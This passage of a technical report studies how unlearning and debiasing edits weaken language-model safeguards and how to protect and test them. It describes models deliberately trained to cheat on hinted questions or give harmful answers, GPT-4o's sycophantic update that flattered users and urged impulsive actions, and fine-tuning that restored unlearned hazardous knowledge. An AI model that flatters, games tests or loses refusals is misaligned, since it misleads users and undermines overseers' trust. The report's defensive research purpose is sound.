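| DPO, then NPO (Llama-3.2-1B) | 0.228 | −0.434 | 0.467 | 0.510 | 0.386 | 97.8% |
| DPO, then NPO (Gemma-2-2B) | 0.697 | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.519 | 0.405 | 96.9% |
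| CAT, then NPO (Gemma-7B) | 0.222 | −0.439 | 0.291 | 0.373 | 0.130 | 100.0% |
| NPO, then CAT (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.045 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.031 | 100.5% |
| Unbias, then CAT (Qwen2.5-7B) | 0.526 | −0.077 | 0.032 | 0.170 | 0.012 | 100.9% |

The deletion in the third row had reversed about 70 percent of DPO's safety gain. With CTDR, it reversed none of that gain and was only slightly less thorough. Final extraction strength was about 0.08 instead of 0.05, so the model typically needed about 92 percent of an answer to complete the rest, compared with 95 percent.

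The last row may matter most in practice, because CAT undid part of the earlier debiasing on all six models. CTDR prevented this in the one pair the team tested.

The penalty alone does not explain why two of the values are far below zero, because it discourages losses of safety but does not reward gains. Once the penalty had blocked the harmful shift, other effects of the deletion may have reduced harmful answers. The models may also have started refusing more requests of every kind. ConflictEval could not detect that, because it does not test harmless questions.

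These six cases are favorable to the method because the team had already found opposing shifts in all of them, and the anchors came from the same datasets as the final tests. The comparison is also with an unprotected edit, so it cannot show whether CTDR does better than simply adding refusals to the training data.

CTDR needs activations from the model before and after its first edit. The developer no longer needs the older model after storing the shifts, but a company that downloads a finished chat model may never have had it. If the company used a published pretrained version as $M_0$, the shifts would reflect both safety tuning and everything else the model learned in between. The developer also needs labeled examples of the earlier risk and must search the layers before training. Each training step requires extra computation for the anchors.

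The penalty does not restrict movement in other directions, so a safeguard that depends on them can still weaken. Each of the six tests also used the penalty to protect only one safeguard. A company that has safety-tuned its model and deleted the man's address from it would need to preserve both results when debiasing the model, and the two penalties might conflict.

### Freezing neurons shared by two risks

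In the CrossRiskEval study, Meng and colleagues also tried their own method, Conflict-Aware Freezing. During an edit, it freezes the weights of conflict-entangled neurons, which raise one risk while lowering another.

For neuron $k$ in layer $\ell$, the frozen weights are

$$\Theta_{\ell,k} = \big\{W_{\text{gate}}^{(\ell)}[k,:],\; W_{\text{up}}^{(\ell)}[k,:],\; W_{\text{down}}^{(\ell)}[:,k]\big\}.$$

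The first two sets determine the neuron's activation, and the third determines what the neuron contributes to the layer's output. The developer trains everything else as usual, with the same loss and data.

The researchers used 200 prompts for each of the two risks to find the neurons. For NPO and misuse on Llama-3.2-1B, the two lists of influential neurons had 787 and 2,884 entries, with 281 in common. The researchers raised and lowered the activation of each shared neuron and kept the 83 that had opposite effects on the two risks. Freezing these 83 neurons holds about half a million of the model's roughly 1.2 billion weights constant.

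The team tested freezing in five cases where an edit had raised another risk:

| Edit and model | Other risk | Neurons frozen | Before the edit | After the ordinary edit | After the edit with freezing | Increase offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbias on Llama-3.2-1B | Privacy agreement | 52 | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35.0% |
| NPO on Llama-3.2-1B | Misuse | 83 | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63.4% |
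| Unbias on Llama-3.1-8B | Privacy agreement | 82 | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78.5% |
| Unbias on Gemma-2-2B | Privacy agreement | 165 | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196.4% |
| NPO on Llama-3.1-8B | Bias recognition | 82 | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100.0% |

Only the NPO case on Llama-3.2-1B concerns refusals of harmful requests. In that case, freezing prevented about eight of the 13 additional failures to refuse per 100 requests. The increase in the last row was fully offset, but it was less than one percentage point.

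The edits were still effective, because the team trained each one until it met the same target as the ordinary version of that edit. MMLU scores were at most 0.68 points below those of the unedited models.

A neuron's activation can still change after its weights are frozen, because earlier layers continue to train and alter its input. The edit can also produce the same side effect by changing neurons that remain trainable. This may explain why freezing offset only part of the increase in three of the cases. The tests compare freezing only with the ordinary edit, so they do not show that these particular neurons had to be frozen, and freezing any 83 neurons might have helped a little.

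Unlike CTDR, freezing doesn't need a model from before the safety tuning, but it does need labeled prompts for both the edit's target and the risk the developer wants to keep low. The team knew which risk to protect against because it had already made the ordinary edit and measured the damage. A company would have to do the same and then repeat the edit with freezing, or choose likely risks in advance and freeze neurons for each. Each additional risk would leave fewer neurons for the edit to change, and any risk the company didn't include would get no protection.

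### Restoring safety after the edit

Sometimes the developer cannot change how the edit is made, for example because a customer has already fine-tuned the model. In 2024, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria proposed restoring such a model's refusals with a safety vector, which applies the arithmetic of task-vector editing in the opposite direction. The developer trains a copy of the safety-tuned model to comply with harmful requests and subtracts the copy's weights from the original's. Adding the result to the edited model should move it back towards refusing:

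$$s = \theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{restored}} = \theta_{\text{edited}} + \alpha s.$$

If the edit changed the safe model's weights by $\delta$, the restored weights are $\theta_{\text{safe}} + \delta + \alpha s$. The method keeps all of $\delta$ and tries to offset the damage by adding $\alpha s$, which pushes the model further towards safety. The deletion may no longer work afterwards, because adding $\alpha s$ can change how $\delta$ affects the model's answers.

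Adding the vector takes almost no computation, and the developer can try the same vector after later edits. Making the unsafe copy takes more work and requires harmful training data, and the copy is dangerous if it leaks. Like any task vector, the safety vector also contains whatever else changed in training. If $\alpha$ is too large, the model may start to refuse harmless requests.

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues proposed later in 2024, uses a similar idea to correct a LoRA update. It takes the difference in weights between a safety-tuned model and a version without safety tuning, then adjusts the update where it departs too far from the direction of that difference. If the model's maker has published both versions, there is no need to train an unsafe copy.

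Both methods address refusals lost through fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether they can repair a model after privacy unlearning without bringing back the deleted data. In ConflictEval, however, repeating ordinary safety tuning brought back very little of the deleted data.

### Making safeguards last through further training

A model's maker can also try to build refusals that survive other people's edits. This would help if another company downloads the model and deletes data from it without trying to protect the refusals.

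*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether suppressed behavior returns after further training. The researchers first trained two kinds of model to misbehave. One cheated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The other, trained on insecure code, gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, such as suggesting expired medicine to someone who was bored.

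The team then suppressed the behavior and trained the models again. In one test, they used the data that had caused the behavior for this training, and in the other, 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples.

Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) builds on an observation by Qi and colleagues that standard safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model may therefore refuse at the start of an answer but continue a harmful one if the opening is already written for it. PEARL trains the model to recover from a bad start. The developer collects bad answers from a misbehaving model, cuts them off at random points and has the model being trained continue from there.

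For each starting point, the model writes several continuations, and each gets a reward $r$ that is high for good behavior and low for bad. Its training signal is its reward relative to the others in the group:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation. (Very large values are capped.) Continuations with a positive $A$ become more likely. Training applies only to the new tokens, so the model does not learn to write the bad openings itself.

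The table shows how often a hint changed a correct answer to the planted wrong one, immediately after suppression:

| Method | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| Fine-tuning on corrected answers | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gradient ascent on cheating answers | 44.7% | 0.6% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

After gradient ascent, Qwen mostly stopped giving right answers, getting less than 1 percent of the questions with hints correct. Its low cheating rate was therefore not a success, even though it makes gradient ascent look like the best method for that model.

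He and colleagues report that in most settings the misbehavior returned less after PEARL than after the other methods, particularly when it was broad and no hint triggered it. The exception was cheating on Qwen3-4B, where ordinary fine-tuning on corrected answers held up better after extensive retraining on the cheating data. Targeted examples may therefore be enough when a developer knows exactly what triggers the bad behavior.

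The results are encouraging for deletion requests, because retraining a model on bad behavior should weaken its safeguards more than removing someone's address would. But neither test used unlearning or debiasing, which change a model differently from ordinary training on new examples. A direct test would apply the unlearning method NPO to a model that learned to refuse through PEARL.

PEARL needs examples of the bad behavior and a reliable way to score answers. It also takes more computation than fine-tuning on fixed examples, because in reinforcement learning the model has to write new answers throughout training. The method's main advantage is that people who edit the model later need none of this. PEARL can protect only against behavior that the model's maker has already identified.

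Deletions can also need protection from later training. Meng and colleagues note that later fine-tuning can partly reverse unlearning, and in 2025 Changsheng Wang and colleagues proposed a method to make deletions more resistant to such fine-tuning.

### Predicting a conflict without training

All these methods would be easier to use if developers knew in advance which edits conflict. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, offer a short decision procedure called Def\Con. It uses only the type of each defense and the order in which the developer applies them:

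1. Check whether both defenses work at the same stage. The stages are changing the data before training, changing the training itself, and changing the trained model or its inputs and outputs. If the stage is the same, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
2. Check how much the second defense changes. If it changes the whole model or all the training data, predict a conflict, because it may override the first defense. If it changes only some records or predictions, or nothing, predict that the two are compatible.
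3. Check whether the first defense makes use of something that is normally a security risk. If it does not, predict that the two are compatible.
4. If it does, check whether the second defense reduces that risk, deliberately or as a side effect. If so, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict that they are compatible.

Some watermarks use a backdoor. The developer trains an image classifier to give a set answer whenever a picture contains a white square, and this response later helps prove that a copy of the model was stolen. If the developer then prunes the model to remove backdoors, the pruning also removes the watermark. Def\Con correctly predicts this conflict in step 4.

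The team tested 30 pairs of defenses on small image classifiers, using pictures of clothes and faces. Def\Con recognized all 22 compatible pairs and five of the eight conflicts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two success rates, was

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{22}{22} + \frac{5}{8}\right) = 81\%.$$

Better settings then removed one of the conflicts that Def\Con had missed, raising the figure to 86 percent. Always predicting that two defenses are compatible would score 50 percent. Def\Con scored 90 percent on another eight pairs from earlier research, but this is a weaker test because the team had used earlier research to refine the procedure.

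The conflicts Def\Con missed are more worrying than its overall accuracy suggests, because a developer who trusts its prediction would not look for them. In one, training for group fairness disabled a method for identifying stolen models, and no other setting the team tried fixed this. In another, pruning a face classifier reduced its accuracy on deliberately distorted images from about 37 percent to zero. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the pruned weights had also supported the earlier protection. Shared weights are a central problem in language models too, and Def\Con does not check for them.

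The team did not build or test Def\Con for language models, and it left out ten pairs in which both defenses change the training. Safety tuning followed by unlearning is closest to those pairs. If both edits count as the same stage, Def\Con predicts that all 144 pairs in ConflictEval conflict, but 57 did. If the second edit counts as a later stage, Def\Con predicts that all 144 are compatible. Its balanced accuracy is 50 percent in both cases.

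Adding more steps of the same kind would not solve this. NPO after DPO weakened refusals on Gemma-2-2B and strengthened them on Gemma-7B, so no rule based only on the types of edit can predict both results. Def\Con is more useful for choosing between an output filter and changing the weights. It correctly predicts that a filter for the man's address is compatible with safety tuning. If the company wants to remove the address from the weights, it has to make the edit and then measure how refusals changed.

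## Testing edited models before release

Tests detect only the losses that testers thought to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The case shows how a change can pass its own tests while the model loses an earlier property, although the update was not a privacy or fairness edit.

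### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones involving user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal, a source of scores for reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

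Two changes that are harmless separately can weaken a safeguard when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals both score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. With one new signal at 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.66. With both at 20 percent each, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested each change separately would miss the problem.

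The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like the update. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for model behavior discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems.

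Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behavior felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over these impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's earlier post about the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

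OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' impressions, and even if an A/B test looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would publish known limitations with each update.

OpenAI published its explanation a week after the release and called it an early assessment, so the exact cause is uncertain. The gap in its tests is much clearer, and a company that deletes personal data from a model could easily leave a similar gap.

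### What to test and what to compare it with

The company that wants to delete the man's address should first list the safeguards its model already has, including those its written policies promise. It then needs a fixed set of test prompts for each, which nobody changes between releases or uses in training. The sets should cover at least:

- harmful requests of every kind that the model should refuse
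- harmless requests that resemble them, because a model that refuses everything would do perfectly on the harmful ones
- personal data that earlier edits deleted
- stereotypes, and accuracy for different groups of people

The third item means that the company must still keep some record of the man's address even after the deletion, so that it can check future releases for the address. It could store a keyed hash, a scrambled version that is useless without a secret key, and compare it with hashes of the model's answers. This would miss an address that the model writes slightly differently, but it avoids keeping a readable list of everything people have asked the company to forget.

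The company should run every test on the edited model, the last release, and the last version that passed a full safety review. Comparing the edited model with the last release shows the effect of the latest edit, while comparing it with the reviewed version shows the combined effect of all edits since that review. The system prompt, settings and automatic judge must be the same each time, so a company that improves its judge must rerun the tests on the older models. If a release combines several changes, the company must test them together.

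The tests should include strong probes as well as direct questions, since CrossRiskEval found a model that refused every direct request for private information but leaked more email addresses than before. Strong probes include unfinished sentences, paraphrased questions and prompts that an algorithm has optimized against the model. If the company publishes the model's weights, it should also test what happens when somebody fine-tunes them. In one experiment on a model that had unlearned hazardous biology, training on five examples from the retain set raised its accuracy on that subject from 29.9 to 62.4 percent, close to the original 64.4 percent.

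However, a strong probe such as fine-tuning may add information to the model as well as detect what is already there. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model then did much better on questions about other invented authors, whom it could not have known. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess, so a rise in accuracy after fine-tuning does not prove that unlearning failed.

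Feng and colleagues' argument about optimized prompts is weaker. They conclude that one such prompt may already have contained the correct answers it recovered, because those answers amount to about 1,430 bits and a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500. But 1,500 bits is only the maximum. The algorithm had optimized this prompt on fewer than ten examples, and it is hard to see how the prompt could have contained the answers to hundreds of other questions.

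A control helps when testing both deletion and refusals. To test deletion, the company can run the same probe on a model that never saw the deleted data and subtract any improvement it finds there. It will not have such a model for a real person's address, but it can compare how readily the edited model completes that address and several invented ones in the same town. When it tests refusals, it should spend equal effort optimizing prompts against the old and new versions. Otherwise the new version may look safer only because the prompts were optimized against the old one.

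The format of a test can also affect its result. Feng and colleagues found that one kind of optimized prompt nearly restored a model's original accuracy when the model picked a letter on a multiple-choice test, but helped little when they scored the text of its answers. Chatbot users mostly read text, so a multiple-choice test alone could mislead.

The company also needs a rollback rule. Before it sees any test results, it should set the largest loss it will accept for each safeguard and decide who can stop the release. It also has to keep the previous version ready to restore. Restoring that version is harder after a deletion than it was for OpenAI, because it still contains the man's address. The company could run it temporarily with an output filter for the address while it redoes the edit with less damage to the safeguards.

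### How many prompts a test needs

ConflictEval's safety test had 404 prompts, and many of its attack success rates were near 0.4. Suppose a company tests the old and new versions of a model on separate samples of $n$ prompts, and both have an attack success rate of about $p$. The 95 percent margin of error on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{404}} \approx 0.068.$$

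The new version could therefore score up to 6.8 points higher or lower by chance. The 11.4-point rise after the deletion on Gemma-2-2B is well outside this margin, but the 4.3-point rise after the same kind of deletion on Llama-3.2-1B is within it. ConflictEval collected three answers to each prompt, but the resulting 1,212 answers are not equivalent to answers to 1,212 independent prompts. Repeating a question shows how much a model's answers vary, but provides little information about requests that are not in the test.

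For a margin of $m$, the company needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

prompts per version. A margin of 2 points takes about 4,600. Even then, a true loss of exactly 2 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. Detecting such a loss 80 percent of the time takes about 9,400 prompts.

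Using the same prompts for both versions usually makes the test much more precise. What matters then is how many prompts change from a safe answer to a harmful one or the reverse. If 10 percent of them do, and the two kinds of change are about equally common, the margin with 404 prompts is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.10}{404}} \approx 0.031.$$

Testing with a margin of 2 points would take only about 960 prompts. The advantage shrinks if the model's answers vary a lot from run to run, because the answers to many prompts would then change by chance.

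An average over all harmful requests can hide a large loss in one category. If the company divides 404 prompts equally among ten categories, each category has about 40, so with separate samples its margin of error is more than 21 points. In safer models, even a doubling of risk can go undetected. If 2 percent of a model's answers to harmful requests are harmful, that is about 8 in 404, and a rise to 16 would not be statistically significant with separate samples.

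A company should therefore approve an edit only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below the limit. Finding no significant loss is not enough, because almost any edit would pass that test with few enough prompts. Suppose the limit is 2 points and the measured increase is 1 point. With a margin of error of 6.8 points, the true increase could be as large as 7.8 points, so the edit fails unless a larger test brings the upper end below 2.

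Testing many safeguards also causes false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level and no safeguard has changed, the chance of at least one significant result is 64 percent. It makes sense to repeat a failed test on new prompts before abandoning an edit.

Randomness in training limits what ConflictEval's single runs can show. It matters less in testing before release, because a company needs to know only about the particular model it will release, and it can test that model as thoroughly as it likes.

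### Small losses over several updates

Deletion requests keep arriving, so the company may edit its model many times. Suppose the attack success rate starts at 40 percent and every update raises it by 2 points. The company tests each version on a separate sample of 404 prompts and looks for a significant increase. The table shows its chance of finding one in a single comparison:

| Updates so far | True attack success rate | Compared with the last release | Compared with the original |
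|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 46% | 8% | 41% |
| 5 | 50% | 8% | 82% |
| 10 | 60% | 8% | over 99% |

If the company compares each version only with the last release, it has an 8 percent chance of catching any given update. The chance of at least one alarm over ten updates is a little better than even, but if the company then repeats the test on new prompts, the flagged update will probably pass. A model that passes after all ten updates will give harmful answers 50 percent more often than it did at the start. Comparing each version with the original model will almost certainly reveal the problem, but perhaps not until the model has lost 6 or 8 points. A larger test would reveal it sooner.

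Assuming a steady loss is pessimistic, because later edits in ConflictEval strengthened refusals more often than they weakened them. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the refusal rate by 2 points, the typical change after ten updates would be about 6 points. The company would still need to compare the edited model with the original to find out whether the rate had risen or fallen.

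A developer should be slow to replace the original model it uses as the baseline for testing edited versions. If it resets the baseline after every major update, later comparisons won't show any weakening of safeguards that happened before the reset. A new baseline should require another full safety review.

### When an edit triggers a new assessment

EU law and companies' own policies could require tests like these. But most of their triggers for testing concern a model's capabilities or the risk of catastrophe, and deleting an address or reducing a stereotype usually affects neither.

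The EU AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the systemic risks, but it does not list the updates that require a new evaluation.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes a provider with duties of its own only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Deletion takes far less computation than that. For Llama 2, a third of the pretraining would be more than 61,000 GPU hours, while the Harry Potter unlearning took about one. If the original developer makes the edit, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, so the developer's existing duties continue.

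The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives more detail, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how OpenAI applies the Code. The company will update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's systemic risks. Examples include a serious incident and further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model.

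A deletion that made a model slightly more likely to help with petty fraud would probably not trigger an update. A deletion that weakened its refusals of cyberattack requests might trigger one, if OpenAI had relied on those refusals when it accepted the risk. But OpenAI would first need reason to believe that the refusals had weakened, which it might not have without a test.

OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It regards an update as unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, which would usually be true after a deletion even if refusals had become weaker. The Code's wording is broader because it also counts changes in a model's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave. OpenAI says it may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. These are the closest thing in the framework to a release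 test for edits, but they are optional.

OpenAI (2026) said when it published this framework that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The older framework applies to updates that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability without suitable safeguards. It defines two such levels, High and the more severe Critical. A fine-tuned version of a model below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have increased significantly. A deletion or debiasing edit would normally be exempt under this rule.

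The exemption makes sense for capabilities, because this kind of edit is unlikely to increase them. A model too weak to help with a major attack also does little catastrophic harm by answering questions about one. But the framework's capability tests cannot detect a loss of refusals, because OpenAI deliberately runs them on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses.

For a more capable model, refusals can be part of the safeguards that OpenAI must document before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, placed the Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, so the exemption could not cover an edited Astra. The framework also says that the company will review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but someone has to find that evidence first.

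OpenAI has since tightened its practices. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the Preparedness Framework would be revised to cover training as well as deployment. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would not apply to an edit made with negative preference optimization (NPO), which is not reinforcement learning. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review to move from research to internal use and another before public release. An edited model might go through the same reviews if OpenAI treats it as a new model.

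Anthropic assesses its models under a Responsible Scaling Policy and publishes the results in risk reports. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists recent changes to the policy, including new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. A privacy or fairness edit is unlikely to push a model over either threshold. Anthropic's assessment should consider whether an edit weakened refusals of requests about such weapons, but these thresholds don't cover a small rise in answers about fraud. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic has added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use.

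The table compares an edit that nobody has tested for side effects with one that tests have shown to weaken refusals of requests about cyberattacks. The answers are interpretations, because none of these rules mentions such edits specifically.

| Rule | Edit with no known side effects | Edit known to weaken these refusals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | No specific trigger | Probably relevant to the general duty to assess systemic risk |
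| Commission guidelines on modified models | No | No, because the test is the amount of computation |
| Code of Practice, as OpenAI applies it | Perhaps a lighter evaluation | Yes, if the refusals were part of the case for accepting the risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Ordinarily no for a model below High | A review of safeguards, if the model is at High or above |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably not | Uncertain |

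OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update goes further than any of these. OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behavior for each launch, and that no launch should count as small. A debiasing edit to ChatGPT would therefore need approval even if it had no effect on capabilities or catastrophic risks. But the promise is voluntary, and OpenAI did not say how much an earlier safeguard would have to weaken to stop a release.
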